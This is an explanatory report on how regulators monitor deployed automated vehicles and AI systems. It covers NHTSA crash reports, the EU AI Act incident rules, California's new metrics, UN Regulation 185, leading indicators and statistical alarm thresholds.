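Outsiders see less than NHTSA does because a company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the version of the automation, whether the car was inside its operational design domain, and the written account. The agency still receives them, but it can't share confidential details with anyone else, including state governments. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identifies three more deadly crashes in NHTSA's records and questions how much the public can learn from records with so much removed. A researcher who doesn't know the version can't tell whether crashes stopped after an update. The Atlanta crash also looks much like one in which the taxi drove into the truck if the written account is missing.

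Consumer Reports (2026), in its comments on the renewal, accepts that some technical details may be trade secrets but argues that companies should rarely, if ever, be able to keep the details of a crash on a public road confidential. This seems right for most of a written account. Police, witnesses and the other driver may already know what happened, so publishing the account gives competitors less new information than publishing the name of the software version.

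### Why the counts cannot rank companies

According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a briefing for a June 2026 hearing, autonomous vehicle companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the preceding 12 months. Since 2021 they had reported 218 crashes with injuries, including 183 with minor injuries and seven with serious ones, and two crashes with deaths. A death in these reports does not mean that the automated car caused it.

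NHTSA expects 5,425 reportable crashes a year involving automated driving systems, nearly six times the number in the California paper, and 3,704 involving Level 2 systems. It made these forecasts to estimate the paperwork, so they should not be cited as crash counts. However, NHTSA reports that the Level 2 forecast is consistent with the number of reports it now receives.

California accounts for 1,352 of the driverless crashes, Arizona for 435 and Texas for 237. Most of the driving happens in California, so its higher count doesn't mean that its streets or companies are the most dangerous. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles in the state between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025.

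The same problem arises when comparing companies. Suppose one company reports 90 crashes and drove 45 million miles, while another reports 12 and drove 2 million. The second company has far fewer reports but three times the crash rate, at 6 per million miles compared with 2. If its cars drive in denser traffic, even comparing the rates would be unfair. The order does not require companies to report their mileage or the number of vehicles they operate, so nobody can calculate these rates from the reports alone.

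Mileage would not be enough to compare the safety of driver-assistance systems, because carmakers differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. Suppose two carmakers' systems each drive 100 million miles. The first maker's cars send crash data automatically, so it learns of 90 of their 100 crashes. The second maker's cars send no data, and it learns of 60 of their 200 crashes from customers and lawyers. The second system crashes twice as often, but its reported crash rate is a third lower. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns of this effect and advises readers not to treat the reports as statistically representative of all crashes.

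The missing mileage limits comparisons between companies, and the carmakers' alliance cites it as a reason the data have limited value. NHTSA can still use the reports to find individual defects, which is their purpose. It describes the order as an early-warning mechanism. It declined to add mileage because of the extra burden, and noted that it can request the figure during an investigation. The burden argument is weak for driverless taxis, because operators already know how far their cars go and California now requires them to report it. It would be much harder to collect comparable mileage for millions of privately owned cars, which use driver assistance for only part of each trip.

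### Events that never become reports

A company has to report only the crashes it knows about. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system. According to Consumer Reports, Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when the investigators called. Ford was collecting data from its cars to evaluate BlueCruise, but had not designed this collection to send crash data. The five-day reporting deadline starts when the company learns of a crash, so Ford's reports would have come weeks after the deaths even if Ford met the deadline.

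Consumer Reports proposes requiring any manufacturer technically able to receive data from its vehicles to identify and report crashes. This would stop a company from using the data to improve its product while remaining unaware of the crashes. The requirement would need limits, since carmakers might respond by collecting less data, and owners may not want their cars to transmit everything they record.

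The order does not require companies to report some dangerous behaviour, even when they know about it. In September 2026 a petitioner asked NHTSA to investigate claims that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the evidence included three links to videos, and the record lists no crashes. Speeding without hitting anything is not a reportable incident, and the agency learned of the allegation from the petition instead. In its 2026 review, NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses, again because of the burden.

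### Medical devices

Faults in diagnostic software are harder to notice than car crashes. Suppose a program examines mammograms from 100,000 women, 600 of whom have cancer. The program used to find 90% of the cancers, but after a change of scanners it finds 85%, so it misses 90 cancers instead of 60. The 30 extra patients are spread over many hospitals, and some will not learn that they are ill for a year or more. Their cases look the same as the 60 that the program would have missed anyway. No doctor has an obvious reason to suspect the software, so perhaps nobody reports anything.

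In the US, a device maker must normally tell the FDA within 30 days when it learns that its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report malfunctions that would be likely to do so if they happened again. Hospitals have reporting duties too, while doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The FDA has collected these reports in a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). The agency warns that the reports alone can't establish how often a problem occurs or which of two devices is safer. Many events go unreported, and the database doesn't record how often people use each device.

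*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined the reports linked to about 950 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2010 and 2023. It concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing whether such devices are safe and effective. Part of the difficulty is that the reports describe individual events, whereas drift, as in the mammogram example, shows up only across many patients. A device with no reports might be very safe, or it might fail in ways that look like ordinary medical error.

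NHTSA can detect failures more easily because a collision leaves damage, witnesses and often a police record. To find errors in diagnostic software, someone has to compare its results with what later happened to the patients. Better report forms would help investigators understand the cases people notice, but would not reveal the 30 extra missed cancers.

### Articles 72 and 73 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act combines incident reports with a duty to look for problems in "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses credit. Article 72 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life. The provider must describe how it will do this in a monitoring plan, which is part of the system's technical documentation. These rules largely don't apply to driverless cars because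 the EU regulates those through its vehicle approval law.

Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, the provider must report serious incidents to the authorities of the country where they occurred. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The provider must report as soon as it establishes that the system caused the incident or probably did, and no later than 15 days after becoming aware of it. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may submit an incomplete report first and complete it later.

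The EU definition includes harm that a system causes indirectly. If a program wrongly gives a patient low priority and the doctor relies on it, the doctor's involvement doesn't remove the duty to report. But the program must still have contributed to the harm, and a provider could argue that the doctor would have made the same decision without it. NHTSA's order mostly avoids this dispute because a company must report a crash when the system was on, whatever caused it. The European Commission published draft guidance in September 2025 to help providers decide which serious incidents to report.

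Regulators can also struggle to tell which reports concern the same product. In *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, Ferrario (2026) imagines a program that sorts emergency patients by urgency. Its provider has licensed it to twelve healthcare institutions and retrains it repeatedly, and engineers at one hospital also modify it. If that hospital reports an incident, it is unclear whether the other eleven institutions are using the same system and face the same danger. Ferrario argues that the Act has no test of its own for whether two systems in use at the same time count as the same. An authority that treats the twelve installations as different systems could miss that incidents at all twelve share one fault.

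None of this has been fully tested yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as the National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules.

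### A study of 480 public incidents

Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) had no official record to examine yet, so in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* they used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures drawn largely from news reports. They began with 1,365 records, kept those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the oversight of systems in use, and removed cases such as scams, misinformation and copyright disputes. This left 480 incidents. They then used a program to search the text and other data for signs that somebody had met each of nine requirements in the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US framework.

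In 77.1% of the incidents, the study found no evidence of the monitoring that Article 72 requires. Organisations detected only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring. Journalists, users, researchers, regulators or court cases brought the other 456 to light. The study rated 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, against 5.3% of the others. Mumtaz and colleagues call this their most consequential finding and suggest that internal monitoring may be the most valuable single step an organisation can take.

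Part of the contrast comes from the method. To decide whether an organisation monitored its system, the program looked for words about monitoring and checked how the incident was discovered. An organisation that found a problem through its own monitoring was therefore likely to score well on monitoring. The study's statistical test shows that the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance, but it can't correct for this overlap between how incidents were discovered and how monitoring was scored. The gap was much smaller on the US framework, which covers more than monitoring (95.8% against 58.1%).

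The percentages also represent few incidents. About 21 of the 24 internally detected incidents showed signs of monitoring, as did about 24 of the 456 that outsiders detected, so outsiders detected slightly more of the incidents with signs of monitoring. With only 24 internally detected incidents, the 95% confidence interval around 87.5% runs from about 68% to 97%.

"Compliant" is also misleading here because the EU duties did not yet apply, and many of the incidents happened before the Act existed. Reporters covering a failure also have little reason to mention the company's monitoring plan. The 77.1% measures how often public accounts lacked evidence of monitoring, not how many companies had no monitoring.

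The sources also affect the finding that outsiders detected 95% of incidents. Suppose AI systems fail 1,000 times. Companies detect 800 of the failures and fix them quietly, so only 10 become public. Outsiders detect the other 200 and publicise them all. A public database would then contain 210 incidents, 95% of them detected by outsiders, even though companies had detected 80% of the failures. Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge this bias, the small number of internally detected cases, and the possibility that organisations with good monitoring are better run in other ways too.

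The study gives a reason to want mandatory reports. Someone relying on public sources usually can't tell whether a company was monitoring its system when it failed, but a regulator with a legal right to the monitoring plan and the underlying data could find out.

### The incentive to stay silent

Even a company that knows about an incident may prefer not to report it. If it considers only its own losses, it is better off reporting when it would lose less by reporting than it expects to lose by concealing the incident. The expected loss from concealment is the chance of discovery multiplied by everything the company would lose if the authority found out.

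NHTSA estimates that each report takes two hours of staff time at an average of about $126 an hour, so filing one costs only about $250. But a company may fear that the report will lead to an investigation, bad publicity, or a pause in service.

Suppose a driverless taxi knocks down a cyclist, who goes to hospital, and the company expects that reporting the crash would cost it $2 million. Failing to report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 a day. If the company hides the crash for 100 days before the authority discovers it, the fine could reach about $2.8 million. The company would still face the $2 million in other costs, so it could lose about $4.8 million in total.

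| Chance of discovery | Loss if discovered | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice, if reporting costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $4.8 million | $0.48 million | silence |
| 50% | $4.8 million | $2.4 million | reporting |
| 10%, and the company also loses its permit, worth $50 million | $54.8 million | $5.5 million | reporting |

With these figures and no threat to the permit, reporting a crash costs less than not reporting it only when the chance of discovery exceeds about 42%. At the daily rate, a single unreported crash would take almost 14 years to reach the order's maximum penalty of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Losing a permit matters more, as Cruise found when California took away its driverless permit over claims that it had withheld part of a crash video.

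Companies don't decide by this calculation alone. Their staff may report because the law requires it or because they don't want anyone else hurt. The calculation still helps identify which reports are most likely to be missing. A crash that sends someone to hospital has witnesses and probably a police report, so hiding it is risky. A dangerous swerve on an empty street at night may leave no evidence except in the company's own records. The order also sets no penalty for failing to report the swerve, so even a small cost of reporting gives the company a reason to stay silent.

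The duty to report also gives companies a reason not to look for incidents. A firm risks a fine if it conceals a crash it knows about, but it breaks no reporting rule if it never finds out. Higher fines don't solve this and may make ignorance more attractive. A duty to monitor, like the one in Article 72, addresses the problem more directly.

### Protected reports in aviation

US aviation found a way to make reporting incidents less risky for the people involved. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood a similar instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

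The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 to pass on warnings like this one. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it to report near misses and their own mistakes. They send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, rather than to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes names and other identifying details, then publishes reports and sends alerts about hazards.

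The FAA has agreed not to use these reports to punish the people who send them. If it learns of an unintentional violation another way, it generally won't penalize a pilot who reported it to NASA within ten days and has a clean recent record. A pilot who reports a mistake therefore gains some protection and risks little. This protection doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System can't measure how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report. It would also need changes to work for driverless cars. A pilot knows what happened in the cockpit and can report it without the airline's permission. In a driverless taxi service, the people who know what happened are remote assistants, test drivers and engineers, who may have signed confidentiality agreements. They would need protection from their employer as well as from the regulator.

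## What can a regulator observe before someone is hurt?

Measures of risky behaviour, such as hard braking, can warn a regulator before anyone is hurt. These are called leading indicators. Lagging indicators, such as the number of injuries, count harm that has already happened. A regulator that relies on incident reports usually learns of a fault only after it has hurt someone.

Leading indicators make trends easier to detect because risky behaviour is far more common than injury. In the invented city with the cargo bicycles, the monthly counts of close passes showed a trend, which a single injury could not have done.

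To be valid, an indicator has to predict harm, meaning that fleets with worse scores later injure more people. It also has to be hard to game, so that a company can't easily improve its score without driving more safely. Hard braking can fail both tests. A car may brake hard because it noticed a pedestrian late, which is a warning sign, or because a child ran out, in which case the braking prevented an injury. If a regulator penalised every hard stop, a company could reduce its total by making the software brake more gently, even when a child runs out. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure often stops working once people have a reason to improve their score on it.

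### California's disengagement reports

For years, the best-known leading indicator for driverless cars was the disengagement, which, according to the California State Assembly, meant that the technology had failed or that the test driver had to take over for safety. California's 2018 rules required companies testing cars to report each year how many miles they had driven in autonomous mode, how often that mode had to be switched off, and why. Dividing the miles by the disengagements gives a figure that looks like a safety score.

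The number of miles driven per disengagement depends heavily on the test drivers. Two companies with equally good software might each drive 100,000 test miles, with the software in each fleet making five mistakes that would cause a crash if nobody stepped in. The first company tells its drivers to take over whenever they have doubts. They do so 100 times and prevent all five crashes. The second tells its drivers to wait until they are sure. They take over 10 times, prevent four crashes and are too late for the fifth. The second company drives 10,000 miles per disengagement and the first only 1,000, so the second appears ten times better even though its test programme is more dangerous.

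The California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the new rules similarly says that the DMV dropped the reports because they mixed precautionary and routine takeovers with real failures and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies had also argued that reporting routine takeovers was a burden. The DMV describes the old rule as covering any deactivation, but the rule's definition covered only failures and takeovers needed for safety. Companies that read the rule differently would have reported different numbers for the same driving.

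The disengagement reports also covered only cars operating under a testing permit. A company with a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service, did not have to file them for that service, so the DMV lost this indicator just as the public began to use the cars.

### What California collects now

The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that some provisions took effect at once and others follow in stages. Companies now report four things, monthly or quarterly, in place of disengagements:

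| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle immobilisation | A driverless car stops in an active traffic lane and cannot continue, so that someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Testing and deployment |
| System failure | A malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably, and a test driver takes over | Only where there is a test driver |
| Hard braking | Braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least 0.5 seconds cuts the speed by 3 m/s or more, in autonomous mode, on a public road with a speed limit of at least 35 miles an hour | Testing only |
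| Miles travelled | The total distance driven | Testing and deployment |

A deceleration of 5 m/s² is about half the acceleration of gravity. At that rate, a car loses 3 m/s, or about 7 miles an hour, in 0.6 seconds, and a car going 35 miles an hour stops in about three seconds and 80 feet. A brief touch of the brakes therefore doesn't count, but most emergency stops do.

Some evidence links hard braking to crashes. The State Assembly's paper cites a study in which 58% of the autonomous vehicle crashes reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. This doesn't prove that sudden braking caused those crashes, since drivers also run into cars waiting at a red light. NHTSA also investigated Cruise over complaints that its cars braked hard unnecessarily and that other drivers then ran into them. It closed the case in August 2024 after a software recall.

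For each hard stop, the company has to report the location, the speed lost and the type of object that set off the braking. An analyst can then separate stops for pedestrians from stops for plastic bags. But the object type comes from the car's own perception software, so if the software mistakes a bag for a child, the company may report an unnecessary stop as a justified one.

The DMV used to learn about immobilisations only from social media and the news. In January 2023 the San Francisco County Transportation Authority complained of unplanned stops that blocked traffic for anywhere from minutes to hours. It thought the known cases were probably a fraction of the total, because most reports came late at night, when few people were around to notice a stopped car. Companies must now report how long the car stood still, what they tried before a person moved it, and whether it blocked an emergency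 vehicle or stopped on rail tracks. They must also report whether several of their cars stopped at the same time, which can reveal a fault that the whole fleet shares.

The definition leaves out some long stops. The State Assembly's paper gives the San Francisco power cut of December 2025 as an example of the problem, but adds that the stopped Waymo cars eventually finished their trips and returned to their depot. Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a taxi that blocks a lane for 20 minutes, then drives off by itself. A company can also reduce its count by having staff advise a stuck car remotely until it moves, instead of sending someone to drive it. That may be good for traffic, but it doesn't mean the software gets stuck less often.

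The system failure measure is narrower than the old disengagement measure. It excludes cautious takeovers, as the DMV intended, but it may also exclude some that would be useful to know about. When a test driver grabs the wheel because the car has misjudged a cyclist, every component may have worked as designed. ISO 21448 covers this kind of hazard. The definition of a system failure includes "degraded" performance, so a strict regulator could insist that such cases count, but a company could reasonably argue that nothing failed.

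The four measures together can miss a problem like the one with the cargo bicycles. Its main symptom was a close pass, which is not one of the measures. The taxis belonged to a commercial service, so the hard-braking rule would not have applied to them. They had no test drivers to take over, they didn't get stuck, and the mileage figure only showed that the fleet was growing.

### Police notices

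California now lets police officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when they see a driverless car apparently break a traffic law, for example by passing someone too closely. The officer leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, hands it to a company representative at the scene, or sends it to the manufacturer. The manufacturer then has 72 hours to forward it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked it for priority review because the car's driving seemed dangerous.

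The notices start on 1 July 2026, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). The State Assembly's paper gives 1 January, but the DMV's instructions to companies are the better authority because the DMV runs the scheme. A company that fails to forward a notice in time risks its permit for driverless testing or deployment.

These notices have an advantage over the four measures in the table because someone outside the company makes the first observation. They can also record dangerous driving that doesn't cause a collision, such as speeding past a school. The DMV can then ask for video from the start of the stop, and for data on the car's speed, braking and distance from whatever was in its path.

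Officers see only a small part of the driving, though. A company whose cars work mainly downtown may receive more notices per million miles because busy city centres have more police than suburbs. Each notice is also an allegation, and the officer may be wrong. The DMV can use the notices to find behaviour worth investigating, but they are a poor basis for ranking companies.

### In-service monitoring in the UN rules

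The UN rules are broader than California's short list. WP.29 adopted them in June 2026 as two texts. UN Regulation No. 185 binds the countries that apply it, while Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records that twelve parties, including the United States, China and the EU, voted for the template on 24 June, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

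Neither text was immediately binding anywhere. Regulation 185 can't enter into force until the six-month period for objections ends, around the end of January 2027. UN News had expected it to take about a month. Countries that use the template decide for themselves what to adopt. A country that finds it can't incorporate the rules explains why in writing, under the procedure in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations, though the text may still influence what American regulators expect.

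Both texts emphasize what happens after approval. The drafting group told WP.29 in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The European Commission's 2022 rules separate a manufacturer's monitoring duty from its reporting duty. Monitoring covers all the evidence the manufacturer collects about its system in use, including data from other sources, while reporting covers only what it passes on to the authority.

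The UN rules call a reportable event an "occurrence", and it doesn't have to be a crash. It can also be a car failing to reach a minimal risk condition when it needed to, or driving outside its operational design domain. Maintenance and repair problems can count too, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* includes the proposed example of a workshop that doesn't follow the manufacturer's repair instructions.

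How quickly a manufacturer has to report depends on how serious the occurrence is. According to Consumer Reports' comments on the January 2026 draft, the manufacturer promptly notifies the authority of critical occurrences, sends short-term reports on significant and critical ones, and reports periodically on broader trends. Prompt notification matters because the authority may need to act after a death before anyone understands the cause. Periodic reports can reveal a slow rise in near misses, which shows up only when someone adds up several months of data.

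It is still not entirely clear which events must be reported. In an April 2026 proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering standards body SAE pointed out that a manufacturer need not report a car that reaches its stopped state in an unsafe place. The regulation doesn't define an unsafe place to stop. This duty also doesn't cover conflicts with other road users while the car is coming to a stop. A manufacturer might therefore not have to report a driverless car that stops on a level crossing under this heading, whereas California specifically asks about rail tracks.

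The United Kingdom listed other defects in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). The definition of a "critical occurrence" is logically inconsistent, some report templates have missing rows or undefined units, and two templates divide the damaged areas of a car differently. These defects affect what an authority can learn from the reports. If two manufacturers interpret "critical" differently, for example, the authority can't tell whether the one reporting more critical occurrences has the worse cars. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) also lists new guidance, dated 13 November, meant to make countries apply the rules in the same way.

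### What the onboard recorder stores

The UN rules require a data storage system for automated driving, which records how the automated system performed, to give investigators the data they need to reconstruct an occurrence. According to Sidley's account of the draft, the storage system must resist tampering, investigators must be able to read it through an electronic interface, and the data must come in standard formats. The manufacturer must also supply the information needed to interpret the data.

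An event data recorder saves a short stretch of data, such as speed and braking, around a crash. A new UN working group, which planned its first meeting for 30 November 2026, is to design requirements for these recorders in automated vehicles. Its proposed tasks include making the recorder more sensitive to minor impacts and helping the data survive a fire.

Recorded data can show what a car's software perceived as well as how the car moved. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car had first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and kept recalculating her path. Investigators could see this because the car had stored what the software perceived, whereas speed and braking data alone would have shown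 only that the car reacted too late.

That kind of reconstruction may become harder. Japan told the UN group in October 2026 that some new driving systems use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera image to driving decision. Such a model does not have to produce a separate label like "bicycle" that a recorder could save. Japan's concerns included limited insight into the model's decisions, trouble reproducing its behaviour and difficulty finding the cause of an accident. It proposed working out whether these systems need their own requirements.

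A recorder also needs a trigger. If only an impact starts a recording, a taxi that passes within two inches of a cyclist may leave no usable data. A trigger that depends on the car's own alarm could have missed the cargo bicycles too.

### Connecting observations to the safety case

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's method uses the safety case to decide what to monitor. Suppose a manufacturer has argued that its cars are safe on narrow streets because they recognise at least 99.9% of bicycles from 100 feet away. If fleet records then show 99%, the cars are missing ten times as many bicycles as the safety case allowed, and the approval has lost part of its justification even if no cyclist has been hurt.

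The UN rules make this connection by requiring manufacturers to investigate occurrences and use what they learn to revise their account of the hazards. The safety case also gets an outside review. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the approval authority does this under Regulation 185, and a designated assessor does it under the template in countries that appoint one. Consumer Reports warns that without independent review, a safety case could become an unchecked statement by the manufacturer. Monitoring carries the same risk, because a company that chooses its own claims, collects its own data and judges its own results can easily set a threshold it will never cross.

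*Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (Perren, Balcombe and colleagues, 2022) proposes a monitoring framework that TRL, a transport research company, designed for the UK's Department for Transport. The framework covers driverless pods and shuttles that travel at up to 20 miles an hour on fixed routes or in a fixed area, but it is meant to extend to other vehicles.

Under one framework, an in-use regulator sets a minimum list of leading and lagging measures for everyone. Each manufacturer adds the measures its own safety case requires, and the operator has a second safety case for the place where the vehicles run. The manufacturer investigates any event that a measure flags. It immediately tells the regulator about any collision that injures someone, and about any event that shows a safety case no longer holds, whether or not anyone was hurt. It reports everything else periodically so that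 the regulator can look for trends.

The requirement to report a broken safety case immediately is the most useful part of the design for catching faults early. The company in the cargo bicycle example would have had to tell the regulator as soon as it found that its software mistook bicycles for street furniture. Under a rule that only covers crashes, it could have waited until a taxi hit someone. Immediate reporting works only if the safety case contains a claim specific enough for an observation to contradict. A claim like "The vehicle responds appropriately to cyclists" is too vague, because almost no observation would clearly contradict it.

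Perren and colleagues also recommend other ways of detecting events, because a vehicle's own triggers miss some. They address the lack of good data on human drivers for comparison as well. Some British lorry and construction fleets already report collisions and near misses under industry schemes. Their professional drivers would be a fairer comparison for a driverless shuttle than the average motorist, since their work is similar to the shuttle's. But people who report their own near misses probably leave many out, while a shuttle's sensors may log every one. The shuttle could then look worse only because its records are more complete.

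### The European Commission's proposals

In October 2026 the European Commission proposed changes to the monitoring part of the UN rules. It wants objective, measurable criteria for each class of occurrence, including thresholds for how much a vehicle's speed changes in a collision, a common measure of severity. It also wants fuller report templates, a clearer division of duties between manufacturers and operators, and rules on which shared data stay confidential. The rules would explicitly require monitoring findings to lead to corrective action and, where necessary, a review of the approval. The Commission also wants to add leading indicators.

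Measurable criteria would fix much of what the UK complained about, but fixed thresholds can create new problems. If a speed change of 8 miles an hour made a collision reportable, a collision with a change of 7.9 would go unreported, and a manufacturer would have a reason to prefer an estimate just below the threshold. A regulator could limit this by also asking for a simple count of collisions below the threshold.

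These are proposals for a second phase of work, which the UN group has planned for 2026 to 2028. They don't change what Regulation 185 would require when it enters into force.

### A test of two indicators

The Commission also presented evidence that leading indicators provide useful information. Researchers tested how well each indicator distinguished crashes from normal driving, using recordings from SHRP2, a large American study in which volunteers drove their own cars fitted with cameras and sensors. The data included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes.

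Distance headway is the gap to the vehicle in front. Time to collision is the time left before an impact if nobody changes speed. When one car follows another in a straight line, it equals the gap divided by the difference in speed. A car travelling at 15 metres a second, 30 metres behind one travelling at 10, has a time to collision of 6 seconds. The two indicators can conflict. If both cars drive at 25 metres a second with a gap of 5 metres, the time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing, but the headway shows that the second driver is tailgating.

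Each indicator's score in the test was its AUC (area under the curve). The curve plots the share of crashes that the alarm catches against the share of normal driving that it flags by mistake, at every possible alarm threshold. The AUC equals the probability that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect indicator would score 1.

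In a small example, the smallest recorded gaps were 2, 4 and 9 metres in three crashes and 6, 12, 20 and 30 metres in four normal trips. The crash has the smaller gap in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a crash and a normal trip. The exception is the crash at 9 metres paired with the trip at 6. The AUC is therefore 11/12, or about 0.92.

Distance headway and time to collision are simple measures, but both distinguished crashes from normal driving well. The Commission reported an AUC of 0.883 for headway and 0.832 for time to collision. This means that when a crash was compared with normal driving, the crash was correctly ranked as riskier about 88% of the time using headway and about 83% of the time using time to collision.

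Forecasting a fleet's crash rate is much harder. One reason is that the gap between two vehicles shrinks to zero as they collide, so an indicator measured until just before impact partly detects a crash that is already unavoidable. To give a useful warning, it would have to work on data from well before the crash, preferably from other trips.

Crashes are also very rare, and the AUC doesn't reflect this. With an AUC of 0.883, a suitable threshold might catch 80% of crashes and wrongly flag 20% of normal driving. That threshold would flag 8 out of 10 crash clips, but also 200,000 out of a million short clips of normal driving. A stricter threshold would raise fewer false alarms but miss more crashes.

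A regulator doesn't need to predict individual crashes, so it could accept many false alarms if fleets with more flagged moments also had more crashes. The AUC doesn't measure whether they do. One fleet might work in slow city traffic, where short gaps are normal and collisions mostly dent bumpers. Another might keep long gaps on fast roads but sometimes fail to see a stopped lorry. The first fleet would look more dangerous by headway, although the second is more likely to kill someone.

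The recordings also show human drivers. A short gap to the vehicle in front is risky for people partly because they need time to react, and a machine may react faster. But a machine can also make mistakes that few people would, such as treating a waiting cyclist as street furniture, and these can happen without a short gap. An indicator that works for human driving may therefore flag some machine behaviour that is safe and miss some that is dangerous.

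In a more convincing test, analysts would define the indicator in advance, measure it in several driverless fleets for some months, and check whether it predicted those fleets' crashes in the following months. The fleets would have to drive in comparable conditions, or the analysts would have to adjust for the differences. The Commission plans further work with other datasets and with data from the field. Until someone has run such a test, regulators can reasonably use headway and time to collision to decide what to investigate, but not to certify that a fleet is safe. Companies could also game headway by adding a few metres to the following distance, which might prevent some rear-end crashes but would not protect cyclists.

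### How much raw data should the regulator have?

Almost every indicator in this section comes from data that a company has selected and summarised. A regulator could ask for the recordings themselves and use them to check the company's counts, apply the same definition to every fleet, and recalculate old figures after changing a threshold. If California decided that braking at 4 m/s² should count, the DMV could not work out from reports of braking above 5 m/s² how often the milder kind had happened.

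Privacy is a serious objection to giving regulators vehicle data. A driverless taxi films everyone it passes, and its trip records can show where a passenger lives, works and sees a doctor. Removing names doesn't help much when a trip starts at someone's front door each morning. A regulator with a whole fleet's recordings would have a detailed record of life in the city, which the police, lawyers or hackers might also want.

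Concerns about trade secrets deserve less weight for most of the measures discussed here. The number of times a car stopped on rail tracks doesn't reveal how its software works. Detailed logs of what the software perceived and planned could help a competitor, so the case for letting the regulator see them without publishing them is stronger.

The regulator may also be unable to read what it receives. Each company stores data in its own way, and an authority with a few engineers could not review what thousands of cars record every day. The DMV accepted this limit for safety cases and asks for a description of how the evidence supports the case rather than all the evidence, which it says may be highly technical and very long. The UN rules require standard formats and explanations from the manufacturer, which should help the regulator read data from the onboard recorder. This would help less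 with a system whose own engineers can't explain a particular decision.

Consumer Reports asks for more detail than totals but less than raw data. For each crash, it wants the company to report whether the car had left its operational design domain, whether a relevant system had failed, whether the car had tried to reach a minimal risk condition, and whether remote staff were helping. It also wants the company to report the miles driven with the system on. An official can read such a report without special software, and it reveals little about passengers.

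The best arrangement is probably routine reports of this kind, a right to demand the recordings of particular events, and occasional audits. Even a small audit can detect missing reports. If a company left out 10% of its immobilisations and the DMV checked 30 emergency calls about its stranded taxis against its reports, the DMV would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one omission. This assumes that the company is as likely to leave out those stops as any others. A dishonest company would be more likely to report stops that somebody had witnessed, so the auditors should also examine recordings from randomly chosen hours of driving.

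## How can a regulator tell a real decline in safety from chance?

Counts of crashes, close passes and hard stops go up and down even when a system's safety stays the same. Investigating every rise will waste much of a regulator's staff time, but waiting for certainty will let people get hurt in the meantime. A regulator can use statistics to estimate how often a given threshold for investigating will trigger false alarms and how long it will take to detect a real change, but it still has to balance one against the other.

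### Setting an alarm for one fleet

Suppose a fleet of driverless taxis has four reportable events in an average week. By chance alone, some weeks have two and others seven. If the events occur independently and at a steady rate, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k events in a week is e^(−4) × 4^k / k!. Now suppose an update doubles the rate to eight a week.

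The simplest alarm goes off in any week with nine or more events. A normal week has a 2.1% chance of reaching nine, and a week after the bad update has a 41% chance. Moving the alarm level improves one of these figures at the expense of the other:

| Alarm goes off at | False alarms in normal weeks | Average time between false alarms | Bad weeks caught | Average wait to catch the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
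| 7 events | 11% | 9 weeks | 69% | 1.5 weeks |
| 9 events | 2.1% | 47 weeks | 41% | 2.5 weeks |
| 11 events | 0.28% | almost 7 years | 18% | 5.4 weeks |
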